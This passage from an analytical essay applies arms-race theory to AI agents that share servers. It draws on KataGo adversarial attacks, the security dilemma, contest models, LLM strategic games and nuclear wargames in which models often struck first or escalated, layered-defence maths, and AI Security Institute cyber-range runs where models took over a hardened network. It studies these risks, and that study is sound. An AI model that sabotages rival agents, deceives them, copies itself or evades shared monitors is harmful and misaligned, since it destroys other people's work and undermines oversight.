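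The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost every game. They trained a new adversary against the protected version. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

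In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games against itself from positions where a ring attack was under way. This training enabled KataGo to defeat the existing adversary, but the adversary began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. The table gives the amount of computing in days of work by one graphics processor.

| Step | Computing cost | Result |
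|---|---|---|
| Passing attack | 20 days | Adversary wins 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead |
| Rule against early passes | None for training | Passing attack loses all 1,000 games |
| Ring attack | 2,223 days | Adversary wins 95.7% against the protected KataGo with enough look-ahead to be superhuman |
| KataGo practises on ring positions | Not reported | Ring attack wins 0 of 50 games |
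| Adversary trains further | 1,155 more days | Adversary wins 47% against the newer KataGo with the same look-ahead |

The ring attack took about 109 times as much computing as the passing attack, so the first defence made attacking harder. But it still took only 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacking KataGo take too much computing to be practical.

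In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for a Go program: training on hand-built attack positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations of the ring attack, so the defenders had learned to counter particular examples of it but remained vulnerable to others.

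Practice against many past opponents made Core War champions stronger on average, but repeated rounds of such practice did not make a Go program safe from the next attacker. Tseng and colleagues considered Go a favourable case for defence because the programs are far better than any human and the game has narrow, fixed rules. General-purpose agents are probably no easier to protect by this method alone.

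The Go results also include a cycle in which KataGo beats human professionals, the adversaries beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversaries. The adversaries were useless at ordinary Go, much as the Core War specialists were poor against anyone except their targets. An agent can therefore be dangerous to one rival without being generally capable. Humans can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the ring attack unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

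### Limits of the evidence

In Digital Red Queen, hide-and-seek and Go, the experimenters chose a goal that set one side against the other. These experiments can show how an arms race develops among programs that have to compete, but not whether agents with ordinary tasks would start one. Sakana AI, which carried out the Core War work with MIT, predicts in its web article *Digital Red Queen* that AI systems will "inevitably" compete as more of them enter the world. That may well be right, but the experiment provides no evidence for it because competition was built in. Tierra comes closer to providing such evidence because Ray set no score, though his programs had nothing to do except copy themselves in a memory that was always nearly full.

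Several of the opponents also could not respond, since the old champions in Digital Red Queen never changed and KataGo stayed fixed while each adversary trained. A rival that was also adapting might change its defence before an attacker had finished practising against the old one, which could speed up the race or make attacks less reliable. Sakana AI suggests future work on programs that evolve simultaneously. Both sides did change together in hide-and-seek and in Tierra, but those agents were far simpler than a language model and could not reason about what a rival would do next.

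None of the programs could refuse to compete, offer to share or agree to stop. In most of these games, doing so would have gained them nothing, because one side's gain was the other's loss. Programs cooperated when the scoring rewarded it. For example, Baker and colleagues' hiders shared a single reward and learned to divide the work, each fetching its own box for the shelter.

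## Why would an agent that only wants to be safe arm itself?

In most of those games, one program could gain only if another lost, so each had a reason to attack. An agent on a shared server might only want its rival to leave it alone long enough to finish its job. It could still arm itself, because it can't be sure that the rival wants the same. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, an idea they developed to explain why states that would all prefer peace sometimes build up weapons against each other.

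### What the argument assumes

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so it acquires power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too. Since none ever feels entirely safe, "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". Robert Jervis later asked, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), why the circle is much worse in some periods than in others.

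The circle arises only where nobody can step in to keep the peace. Many servers have safeguards, since the operating system enforces permissions and an administrator can reserve memory for each job. But the two agents that fought over a server in the opening example both had administrator rights, so each could undo whatever protected the other, and their owners might not read a complaint before morning.

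The parties also have to be uncertain about each other's intentions. Jervis pointed out that a state can't remove this uncertainty by learning that its neighbour is peaceful now, because the neighbour's leaders may change their minds or lose power. An agent can change faster than a government, because its owner can rewrite its instructions or switch it to a different model within a day.

Finally, protection has to be capable of harming others. Jervis observed that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody except criminals. Britain, however, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. A backup protects an agent as harmlessly as window bars, but a script that kills every unfamiliar program could, like the navy, harm others.

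### How fear changes the choice

When two agents had a twelve-hour night to divide, an agent that feared nothing still had a reason to arm against an unarmed rival, because arming got it most of the night. To isolate the effect of fear, suppose each job needs only six hours, so neither agent gains from having more than half the night. An agent that arms alone now completes only five hours of work by morning, because its guard script slows down its own job. The other figures stay the same. The table shows how many hours of work the agent completes.

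| | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent does not arm** | 6 | 1 |
| **Agent arms** | 5 | 3 |

It is now an equilibrium for both agents to hold off, and also for both to arm. Jervis described this pattern with the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Rousseau in which hunters can trap a stag only if they all cooperate. Every hunter would rather have stag than rabbit, but one who expects someone else to chase a rabbit will do the same.

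Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the chance that its rival arms. On average, the agent completes 6 − 5*p* hours if it holds off and 5 − 2*p* hours if it arms, so arming is better whenever *p* is above one third. An agent that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold off should therefore arm. If the rival works this out, it has more reason to arm too.

Jervis thought that the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else, and the example supports this. If the agents saved their progress often enough for an unarmed victim to finish two hours of work instead of one, the threshold would rise from one third to one half. At three hours, arming would never be the better choice. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do, and an agent that can restart from a recent save is in much the same position.

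### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, which together produce four possible worlds. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory or to protect one's own. The second is whether observers can tell defensive means from offensive ones.

| Which side has the advantage? | Can others tell defence from attack? | What Jervis expected | What it might look like on a server |
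|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and peaceful states behave like aggressors | Agents guard their jobs by killing other programs, and a killed job loses all its work |
| Defence | No | A security dilemma, but states can often all be fairly safe | Agents use the same scripts, but jobs save often and restart quickly |
| Attack | Yes | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Agents rely on harmless backups, which an attacker can easily find and delete |
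| Defence | Yes | Doubly stable | Each job runs in its own container with memory reserved for it |

The relative cost of attack and defence affects arms races. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, each response can be smaller than the build-up that prompted it, and the exchange dies down. Estimating these costs for AI agents is a separate and harder problem.

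The same balance determines whether a state gains by striking first with the forces it already has. If it does, a crisis can turn into war even when neither side has built anything new. For example, an agent that expects its rival to kill its job at midnight has a reason to kill the rival's job just before then.

A mistaken belief that attack has the advantage over defence can do as much damage as a real advantage. Before the First World War, European leaders thought attack had a large advantage, so they reacted sharply to each other's military spending and felt strong pressure to move first once war seemed likely. During the war, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. An agent could make the same mistake if its training or instructions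 led it to overestimate how well a first strike works.

Jervis thought most periods of history most resembled the world where defence has the advantage but looks much like attack. That is mildly encouraging, because peaceful states there can usually find policies that keep them all reasonably safe.

### Could an agent show that it is peaceful?

One objection is that a peaceful agent can choose protection that cannot hurt anyone, such as backing up its files or reserving memory through the scheduler, and leave other programs alone. Jervis largely accepts this argument for states. When defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor reveals itself by building weapons for attack.

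The signal fails if harmless protection doesn't work well enough. When attack has a great advantage over defence, even a state that wants no one else's territory may find pure defence too expensive and buy offensive weapons. Similarly, if a program kept deleting an agent's backups, the agent would have a reason to stop that program.

Aggressors also want good defences. Hitler built a line of forts, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Similarly, an agent that has made its job almost impossible to kill can attack other jobs with little fear of retaliation. Its rivals may therefore worry about its defences even though the defences harm no one.

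Some measures protect one agent while threatening others. An agent that removes every other account's administrator rights stops the others from killing its job, but also stops them from protecting theirs. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, whom Jervis quotes, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this went too far, since a fort can't occupy a neighbour's land. Similarly, an agent can't use a backup to kill another agent's job.

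The biggest problem for agents is probably how quickly they can arm themselves. Jervis expected peaceful states to have warning of an attack, because building offensive weapons takes time and is hard to hide. An agent can take only seconds to write a script that kills other jobs, and can hide it until it runs. Other agents can therefore infer little from its peaceful behaviour about what it will be able to do an hour later.

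Software has an advantage over tanks because an agent can let its rival read the exact script it uses. But the rival will be reassured only if it can check that the agent is running that script and will not replace it, so the agents may need a way to make binding commitments.

### When does each response call for a bigger one?

Lewis Fry Richardson served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began to describe the causes of war in equations while he was there, as the economist Ron Smith recounts. In the notation of *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, Richardson's equations for two countries are:

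d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The two sides' levels of arms are *x* and *y*, and d*x*/d*t* is the speed at which *x* changes. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly fear of the other side's arms makes each side build. The constants *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds each side back. The terms *g* and *h* represent each side's grievances and are negative for a side that is content.

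Suppose *y* stays fixed for a while. Then *x* settles where building and burden cancel out, at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so each extra unit of the rival's arms eventually leads to *k*/*a* extra units in response. The rival answers each of those with *l*/*b* units of its own. One unit of arms therefore comes back as *kl*/*ab* units after a full exchange. If this is less than one, the responses shrink and the race settles down, so the condition for stability is:

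*ab* > *kl*

When it holds, the two sides settle at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*).

For example, let *a* and *b* equal 2 and all the other constants equal 1. Then *ab* is 4 and *kl* is 1, so the race is stable, and both sides settle at 1. If they start with no arms, each reaches about 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.95 after three. If they start at 3 each, d*x*/d*t* starts at 3 − 6 + 1 = −2, and both sides disarm toward 1.

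Now let *k* and *l* equal 3, so that *kl* is 9 and exceeds *ab*. Starting with no arms, each side has about 1.7 units after one unit of time, 19 after three and 147 after five. Nothing in the equations stops this growth.

One calm side can be enough to prevent a runaway race. If *k* is 3 but *l* is 1, the race is still stable because *kl* is 3, which is less than 4. The fearful side settles at 5 and the calm side at 3, both above the level of 1 they would reach if both were calm.

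Agents that want only to be safe would have no grievances, so *g* and *h* would be zero. If fear is weak, any arms they have then decline toward zero. If fear is stronger, with *k* and *l* at 3, both sides can stay unarmed only as long as nothing disturbs them. If each side starts with 0.01 units of arms, both pass 1 unit after about 4.6 units of time. A false alarm could start this buildup, as when an agent mistakes a memory failure for sabotage.

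In the equations, protective steps alone can drive a build-up, but only if the agents react to each other strongly enough relative to how much the burden holds them back. If each agent answers a new guard script with a less burdensome one, the exchange ends.

The evidence for Richardson's equations is weaker than it first appears. Jervis says that they fit the years before 1914 well, but Smith notes that Richardson drew on the account of Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, who blamed the war on armaments. A good fit to that period is therefore expected and gives the equations little support. Smith also cites the historian Joseph Maiolo's warning that "race" is a misleading metaphor, because arms races lack the clear start and finish line of an athletic race.

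The equations leave out agents' foresight, because each side reacts only to current levels of arms. They also set no upper limit on arms, but two agents that share a twelve-hour night can't spend more than twelve hours on scripts between them. A runaway race on a server would probably stop growing once scripts took up most of the machine's time.

### How much do rivals waste?

Arming can use up most of what the agents are competing for even if it never escalates. Economists study this kind of waste with models of contests. Corchón's *The theory of contests* contrasts this approach with the part of economics that assumes voluntary trade and clear property rights, which agents don't have if they can all take over the same machine.

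In the simplest contest, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. If one of them spends *e* and all of them together spend *E*, its average gain is:

*V* × *e*/*E* − *e*

A rival keeps adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when *V*(*E* − *e*)/*E*² = 1. If all *n* rivals are alike, *E* equals *ne*, so each puts in *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² and their total effort is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The same calculation applies if the rivals divide the prize in proportion to effort instead of one winning it all.

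In the next table, the prize is the use of a server for one twelve-hour night, and the effort is the machine time that agents spend fighting over it.

| Number of agents | Spent by each | Spent together | Share of the night wasted | Useful work each completes | Useful work each if none fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Half | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 9 hours | Three quarters | 45 minutes | 3 hours |
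| 10 | 1 hour 5 minutes | 10 hours 48 minutes | Nine tenths | 7 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |

In larger groups, each agent spends less time fighting, but the total time wasted is greater. An owner who checked a single agent might see only an hour of fighting and miss that almost none of the night went into useful work. This isn't an arms race, though, because the time spent fighting stays the same from night to night unless more agents join.

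Real waste may differ from these figures because it depends on how much contestants value each additional unit of the prize, as Dickson et al. (2022) show in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*. If that value falls quickly enough, they can spend more than a small prize is worth and relatively little on a large one. Agents with fixed tasks could easily be like this, since they badly need enough hours to finish and have no use for more. They might fight hard over the last free hour before a deadline and hardly at all over an idle machine.

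### A direct test with language models

These theories predict what agents would do if they reasoned or reacted in certain ways. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested whether language models behave this way. In each period of a repeated game, the agents simultaneously chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking a peaceful rival, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacked.

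Chupilkin ran 320 games, 80 in each of four versions, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The last column of the table is calculated from Chupilkin's counts of how many agents attacked.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81.3% | 62% |
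| Two agents, told that there are ten periods | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 42.5% | 26% |

Adding a third agent would raise the share of games with an attack even if no agent became more aggressive, because one attack is enough to end a game. But each agent was also more likely to attack when there were three. GPT-5's reasoning included "if any would attack, attacking avoids my worst", and having two rivals instead of one makes it more likely that one of them will attack.

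When the agents knew the game would last ten periods, many reasoned backwards. In the last period, restraint can't earn future cooperation, so both agents should attack. That leaves no cooperation to protect in the ninth period, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Three quarters of these games ended in the first period.

Some of the agents' written reasoning closely matches the security dilemma. In one of the basic games, GPT-5 chose to attack because "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". An agent that cared only about safety might give the same reason. Chupilkin cautions that such text is an explanation the model generated, not a direct view of how it decided.

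The choice of model also made a large difference. In the basic version, 19 of GPT-5's 20 games ended in an attack, but none of Sonnet's did. The structure of the game matters too, since all of Sonnet's games ended in an attack when it was told the number of periods.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of whether agents arm for safety. The prompt ranked attacking a peaceful rival as the best outcome, so an agent could attack out of either greed or fear. A ranking with mutual restraint at the top, as in the stag hunt, would separate the two motives much better. The agents also had no way to arm or protect themselves without ending the game. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before either agent had anything to respond to. The results support the idea that models may strike first under uncertainty, but they show no escalation.

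### Wargames

Other researchers have used wargames, which do allow escalation. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne objected that studies of this kind usually involved single decisions or very simple payoffs, so reputation and learning had little chance to matter.

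Payne had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally turning into something more extreme.

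The models escalated readily. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes, in 95% of games. After one side took a nuclear-level action, including threats, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

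GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its typical peak level of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

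Recognising the security dilemma did not always stop a model from escalating. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then escalated sharply, because it expected rivals around the world to see retreat as weakness. Two copies of GPT-5.2, by contrast, played forty turns of an alliance crisis without going beyond nuclear threats.

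### Why heads of state are a poor guide to agents on a server

Payne's results are weak evidence about agents that share a server, mainly because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and its opponent lost the same amount. A model could not do well by finishing its own work and leaving the other side alone. On a server, two agents can often both succeed, and neither is rewarded for intimidating the other.

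The roles mattered too. The models played leaders with reputations to defend, in a setting that resembled the early Cold War, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that different models behaved very differently in the same roles, so the setting can't have dictated their choices. That is a fair point about the differences between models, but their shared refusal to make any concession could well come from playing a proud leader in a game about territory.

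An agent with an ordinary task has options that Payne's leaders lacked. It can ask its owner for help, wait for the other job to finish or report that it failed. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks, GPT-5.5 reported failure when its budget fell short. This was a kind of concession, but nothing in the task made it seem humiliating.

The findings about deadlines and accidents may carry over better. Agents often work to deadlines, and one that is about to miss its deadline has less to lose from a risky move. Accidents are also normal when agents share a machine. In Payne's games, the side that suffered an accident knew it was unintended, but the opponent saw only a more aggressive action. Similarly, if an agent's cleanup script deleted a rival's files by mistake, the rival would see the deletion but not know it was unintended.

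A better test of the security dilemma would give two agents ordinary tasks and no reward for harming each other. Each agent could choose between protection that affects nobody else and protection that also threatens its rival, and could see what the rival had chosen the night before. If agents picked the threatening kind even when the harmless kind worked just as well, the need for safety would not explain their choice. If they picked it only when harmless protection failed, and then kept answering each other with measures that used more resources, they would fit the pattern Herz described.

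## Does attack or defence gain more as agents grow stronger and more numerous?

An agent that only wants to be safe can rely on harmless protection as long as it works, which depends on the offence-defence balance: the resources an attacker needs, relative to a defender, to reach a given chance of success. Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst where attack has the advantage, so it matters which way AI moves the balance. Stronger agents find more weaknesses but can also repair more, and a larger population can supply guards as well as attackers.

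### What agents can do to each other

An agent can shut a rival out of a resource by revoking its access or by occupying the resource first. It can sabotage the rival's work by stopping its programs or corrupting its files. It can deceive the rival with false information, such as a notice that the server is about to restart, or impersonate the rival so that others act on orders it never gave. It can also flood the rival with more requests than it can handle. An agent can also copy itself, which attacks nobody directly but uses up capacity and makes the agent harder to stop.

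Agents have protections against most of these attacks, but some protections are themselves attacks.

| Protection | What it guards against | Effect on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Backups in the agent's own storage | Sabotage | None |
| Software with a proof that certain faults can't occur | Break-ins that rely on those faults | None |
| Signed messages, which show who sent them | Impersonation and some deception | None, unless one agent controls who can sign |
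| A container with reserved memory | Being shut out, and some sabotage | None if the agent reserves what it needs, but shuts others out if it reserves more |
| Monitoring | Sabotage and break-ins | None if it covers only the agent's own files, but exposes others' work if it covers theirs |
| Spare copies on other machines | Deletion | Uses capacity that others may need |
| Removing other accounts' rights | Sabotage and being shut out | Leaves others unable to protect themselves |
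| Stopping every unfamiliar program | Sabotage | Destroys others' work |

A defence that acts on other agents' programs or resources is also an attack, whatever the agent's reason for using it, while one that acts only on the agent's own work and share of the machine is harmless.

An agent acting alone can't counter every attack without doing harm. If a rival floods a connection they share, guarding the agent's own files won't help. Whoever runs the connection has to limit each user's share. If nobody does, the agent can put up with the flood, send more requests itself or stop the rival.

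### Malware that removes other malware

Malware, which its makers plant on other people's machines, is a real precedent for programs that fight over a computer. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. Within days, someone released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia's maker may have meant it purely as protection, but it did a lot of harm by searching so aggressively for other machines that it clogged networks.

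Other cases look more like arms races. In early 2004, the Netsky worm deleted two rivals, Bagle and MyDoom. The worms' programmers insulted each other in messages hidden in their code and released dozens of new versions within a few months. In 2010, the seller of SpyEye, a program for stealing bank logins, added a feature that removed its main competitor, Zeus. Later that year, Zeus's developer reportedly gave its code to SpyEye's developer, ending the rivalry in something like a merger.

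Attack and defence can be closely linked, as they were in Mirai, malware that took over hundreds of thousands of home cameras and routers in 2016. On each device, Mirai stopped rival malware and shut down the remote-login services that other intruders could use. This protected Mirai but also locked out the device's owner. After Mirai's makers published its code, other people built variants that competed for the same devices.

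These programs fought because people designed them to, usually for money, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent with an ordinary task would do the same. They suggest that evicting rivals benefits a program when a machine is worth more to a single occupant and nobody enforces rules. The malware writers took days or weeks to respond to each other, whereas an AI agent could write a similar feature in minutes.

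### How the balance changes as both sides grow

In the simplest contests, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so doubling everyone's effort doesn't change the balance between attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that many real conflicts behave differently.

They describe a conflict with a contest success function, a rule that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. If the attacker invests *A* and the defender *D*, expected success is F(*A*, *D*). They then define two measures of the balance:

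Ratio for success = *D* / (the smallest *A* for which F(*A*, *D*) = *S*)

Success from a ratio = F(*D*/*R*, *D*)

The first measure is the defender's investment divided by the least the attacker must invest to expect a chosen level of success, *S*. The second is the level of success the attacker can expect when the defender invests *R* times as much as the attacker. On both measures, a higher number means that attack is easier.

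Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to flaws in software. A program has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them until none are left. The two sides search at random, and what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds. If the defender finds a flaw, it fixes it, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the expected number of usable flaws is:

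*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

For a program with ten flaws, equal effort on both sides gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Growth on both sides favours attack until each spends 5, and defence after that. The other measure shows the same pattern. An attacker must spend 2 to expect one usable flaw when the defender spends 5. It must spend 5 when the defender spends 8, and 10 when the defender spends 9. If the defender spends more than 9, the attacker can't expect a usable flaw however much it spends.

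The early advantage for attack is weaker than it sounds. The defender fixes flaws throughout, so the attacker's return on each unit of effort falls from the start. The attacker's total return rises only because it is also searching harder.

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion. Suppose an army guards ten mountain passes, each with room for ten soldiers from each side, and each defender stops two attackers. If both armies have 20 soldiers, the defender puts two in every pass. The attacker sends ten into each of two passes and loses four in each, so twelve get through. If both armies have 50, the defender puts five in every pass, enough to stop all ten attackers who fit, so nobody gets through. Agents that guard the entrances to a network could benefit from greater numbers in the same way, but only if someone limits how many attackers can use one entrance at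 a time, because software lacks the natural limit of a mountain pass.

Defence does not always catch up. In another of their examples, a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If it fires one at each missile and 90% hit, one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. More interceptors don't help unless the ship can fire more of them per missile or block every path to it at once. Monitors that have to catch each attack separately may face the same problem, so adding agents on both sides could let more attacks succeed.

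The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. AI agents now write a lot of code, some of it faulty, so the defender may never reach the bottom row of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defence would have a decisive advantage in the long run if tools could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

Attackers and defenders may also find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If both sides' tools find flaws in exactly the same order, equal effort never gives the attacker a flaw that the defender has missed. This could matter a lot for agents built on the same model, since they tend to behave alike. The defender benefits only if it searches as hard as the attacker and fixes the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them.

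### Can layers of defence hold off a huge number of attackers?

Defenders can protect a system by finding every flaw, or by layering several defences so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) examines whether layering could work against very large numbers of AI attackers that each try something different. Large numbers are more dangerous when the attempts differ, because copies of an ordinary worm all try the same thing and so usually all succeed or all fail against a given target.

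Suppose a target has *n* defences, and an attempt succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Each defence fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. With *N* now standing for the number of attempts, the chance of at least one breach is:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

When both *L* and *p*ⁿ are small, the number of attempts a target can face at a given level of risk is roughly:

*N* ≈ *L*/*p*ⁿ

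If an attacker must get past every defence, and each fails independently with probability *p*, then each added defence multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by 1/*p*. In one of Lohn's examples, a target has ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, and the chance that any of five attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. With five million attempts, at least one would almost certainly succeed, but adding seventeen more defences would bring the chance back below 0.1%.

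Attackers in this first model learn nothing from their failures. In a second model, an attacker that gets past a defence can get past it every time afterwards, so it has to beat each one only once. On average, the number of failed attempts it needs in total is:

*M* = *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance, *d*, of detecting the attacker. If that happens, the defender throws the attacker out and repairs everything it broke. Let *u* = 1 − *d* be the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed. The chance that one attacker gets through undetected is *u*ᴹ, and with *K* attackers the chance of at least one breach is:

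*L* = 1 − (1 − *u*ᴹ)ᴷ

Lohn works through a case with 15 defences that each take 20 attempts on average to break, a 5% chance of detection per attempt, and 100,000 attackers. An attacker fails 19 times per defence on average, or 285 times in all. The chance that it goes undetected through all 285 failures is 0.95 to the power of 285, or about 4.5 in ten million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is 4.4%.

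When defences are hard to break and detection is weak, a defender can check roughly whether it has enough protection with this condition:

*nd*/*p* − ln *K* > 1

In practice, the left side should exceed one by a few. In the example it is 15 − 11.5, or 3.5. Because the number of attackers enters only through its logarithm, a thousand times as many attackers would raise ln *K* by 6.9, which seven more defences of the same quality would offset. Doubling the number of attackers raises the chance of a breach to 8.6%, while doubling the number of defences cuts it to about two in a hundred million.

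But 4.4% is too low, because the formula assumes every attacker needs exactly the average number of attempts. In practice, some would be lucky and break several defences in fewer attempts, and among 100,000 attackers those few determine the result. If the number of failures varies at random, the chance of getting past one defence unnoticed is *p*/(1 − *u*(1 − *p*)), or 51%, compared with 38% if every attacker fails exactly 19 times. Over 15 defences, this difference raises the chance of a breach from 4.4% to about 99%.

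Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction, because a few more defences offset a huge number of attackers. With 22 defences, the chance falls back below 5%, and with 30 it is about 0.02%. However, a defender that stopped at 15 would be at serious risk.

The model's results also depend heavily on how often the defender notices an attempt. By Lohn's formula, a defender that noticed only 1% of attempts would need about 77 defences to do as well as one that noticed 5% and had 15. If the defender noticed none, an attacker that learns would eventually get past any number of defences. Defenders can gain time by adding delays, for example by locking an account after several failed logins or by asking a person to approve risky actions.

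Adding more layers also has drawbacks. Lohn notes that defences can slow down computers and get in users' way. A large company might manage 22 layers, but an agent with one night to finish a job could spend most of that night on protection.

### What if the defences fail together?

The largest doubt about these results is whether the defences fail independently. If each of ten defences fails 43% of the time, independently of the others, an attempt gets past all ten about once in 4,600 tries. If all ten fail for the same reason, an attempt gets past them 43% of the time. The chance of at least one breach in five attempts is then 94%, compared with 0.1% if the failures are independent.

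Even a small shared weakness makes a breach much more likely. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a flaw that defeats all ten defences at once. The chance of a breach in five attempts is then about 5%, fifty times as high as before. In a thousand attempts, a breach is almost certain. Adding more defences with the same flaw doesn't reduce the 1% chance.

AI could make such shared weaknesses common. A company might use one model to filter incoming messages, monitor its logs and approve changes. A message that fools one of these three defences may then fool them all. All the protections on a server can also fail together if they rely on the same operating system. A defender would do better to combine different kinds of protection, such as a backup that no AI agent can delete and a monitor built on a different model.

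A defender benefits when its attackers resemble each other. If 100,000 copies of one agent try much the same things, they may amount to only a few hundred independent attempts. But similarity among its own defences hurts the defender, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger when everyone uses the same model.

Attackers might also share what they learn. Lohn leaves this out because attackers would be wary of sharing widely in case defenders were listening. Copies of one agent with a single owner would have less reason to worry. Sharing would help them little if the defender repaired every broken defence after each detection, because the whole group would have to start again. But if the defender only threw out the agent it had caught, the others could carry on from where that agent stopped. Lohn also leaves out a benefit to defenders, since a repair made after one attack can stop other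 attackers.

### Tests and attacks in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how far models can get against layered defences. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network had separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that looked for attacks on each machine. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

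In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports results from a cyber range run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

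The models improved quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, weakly defended AISI network, though AISI reported that it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

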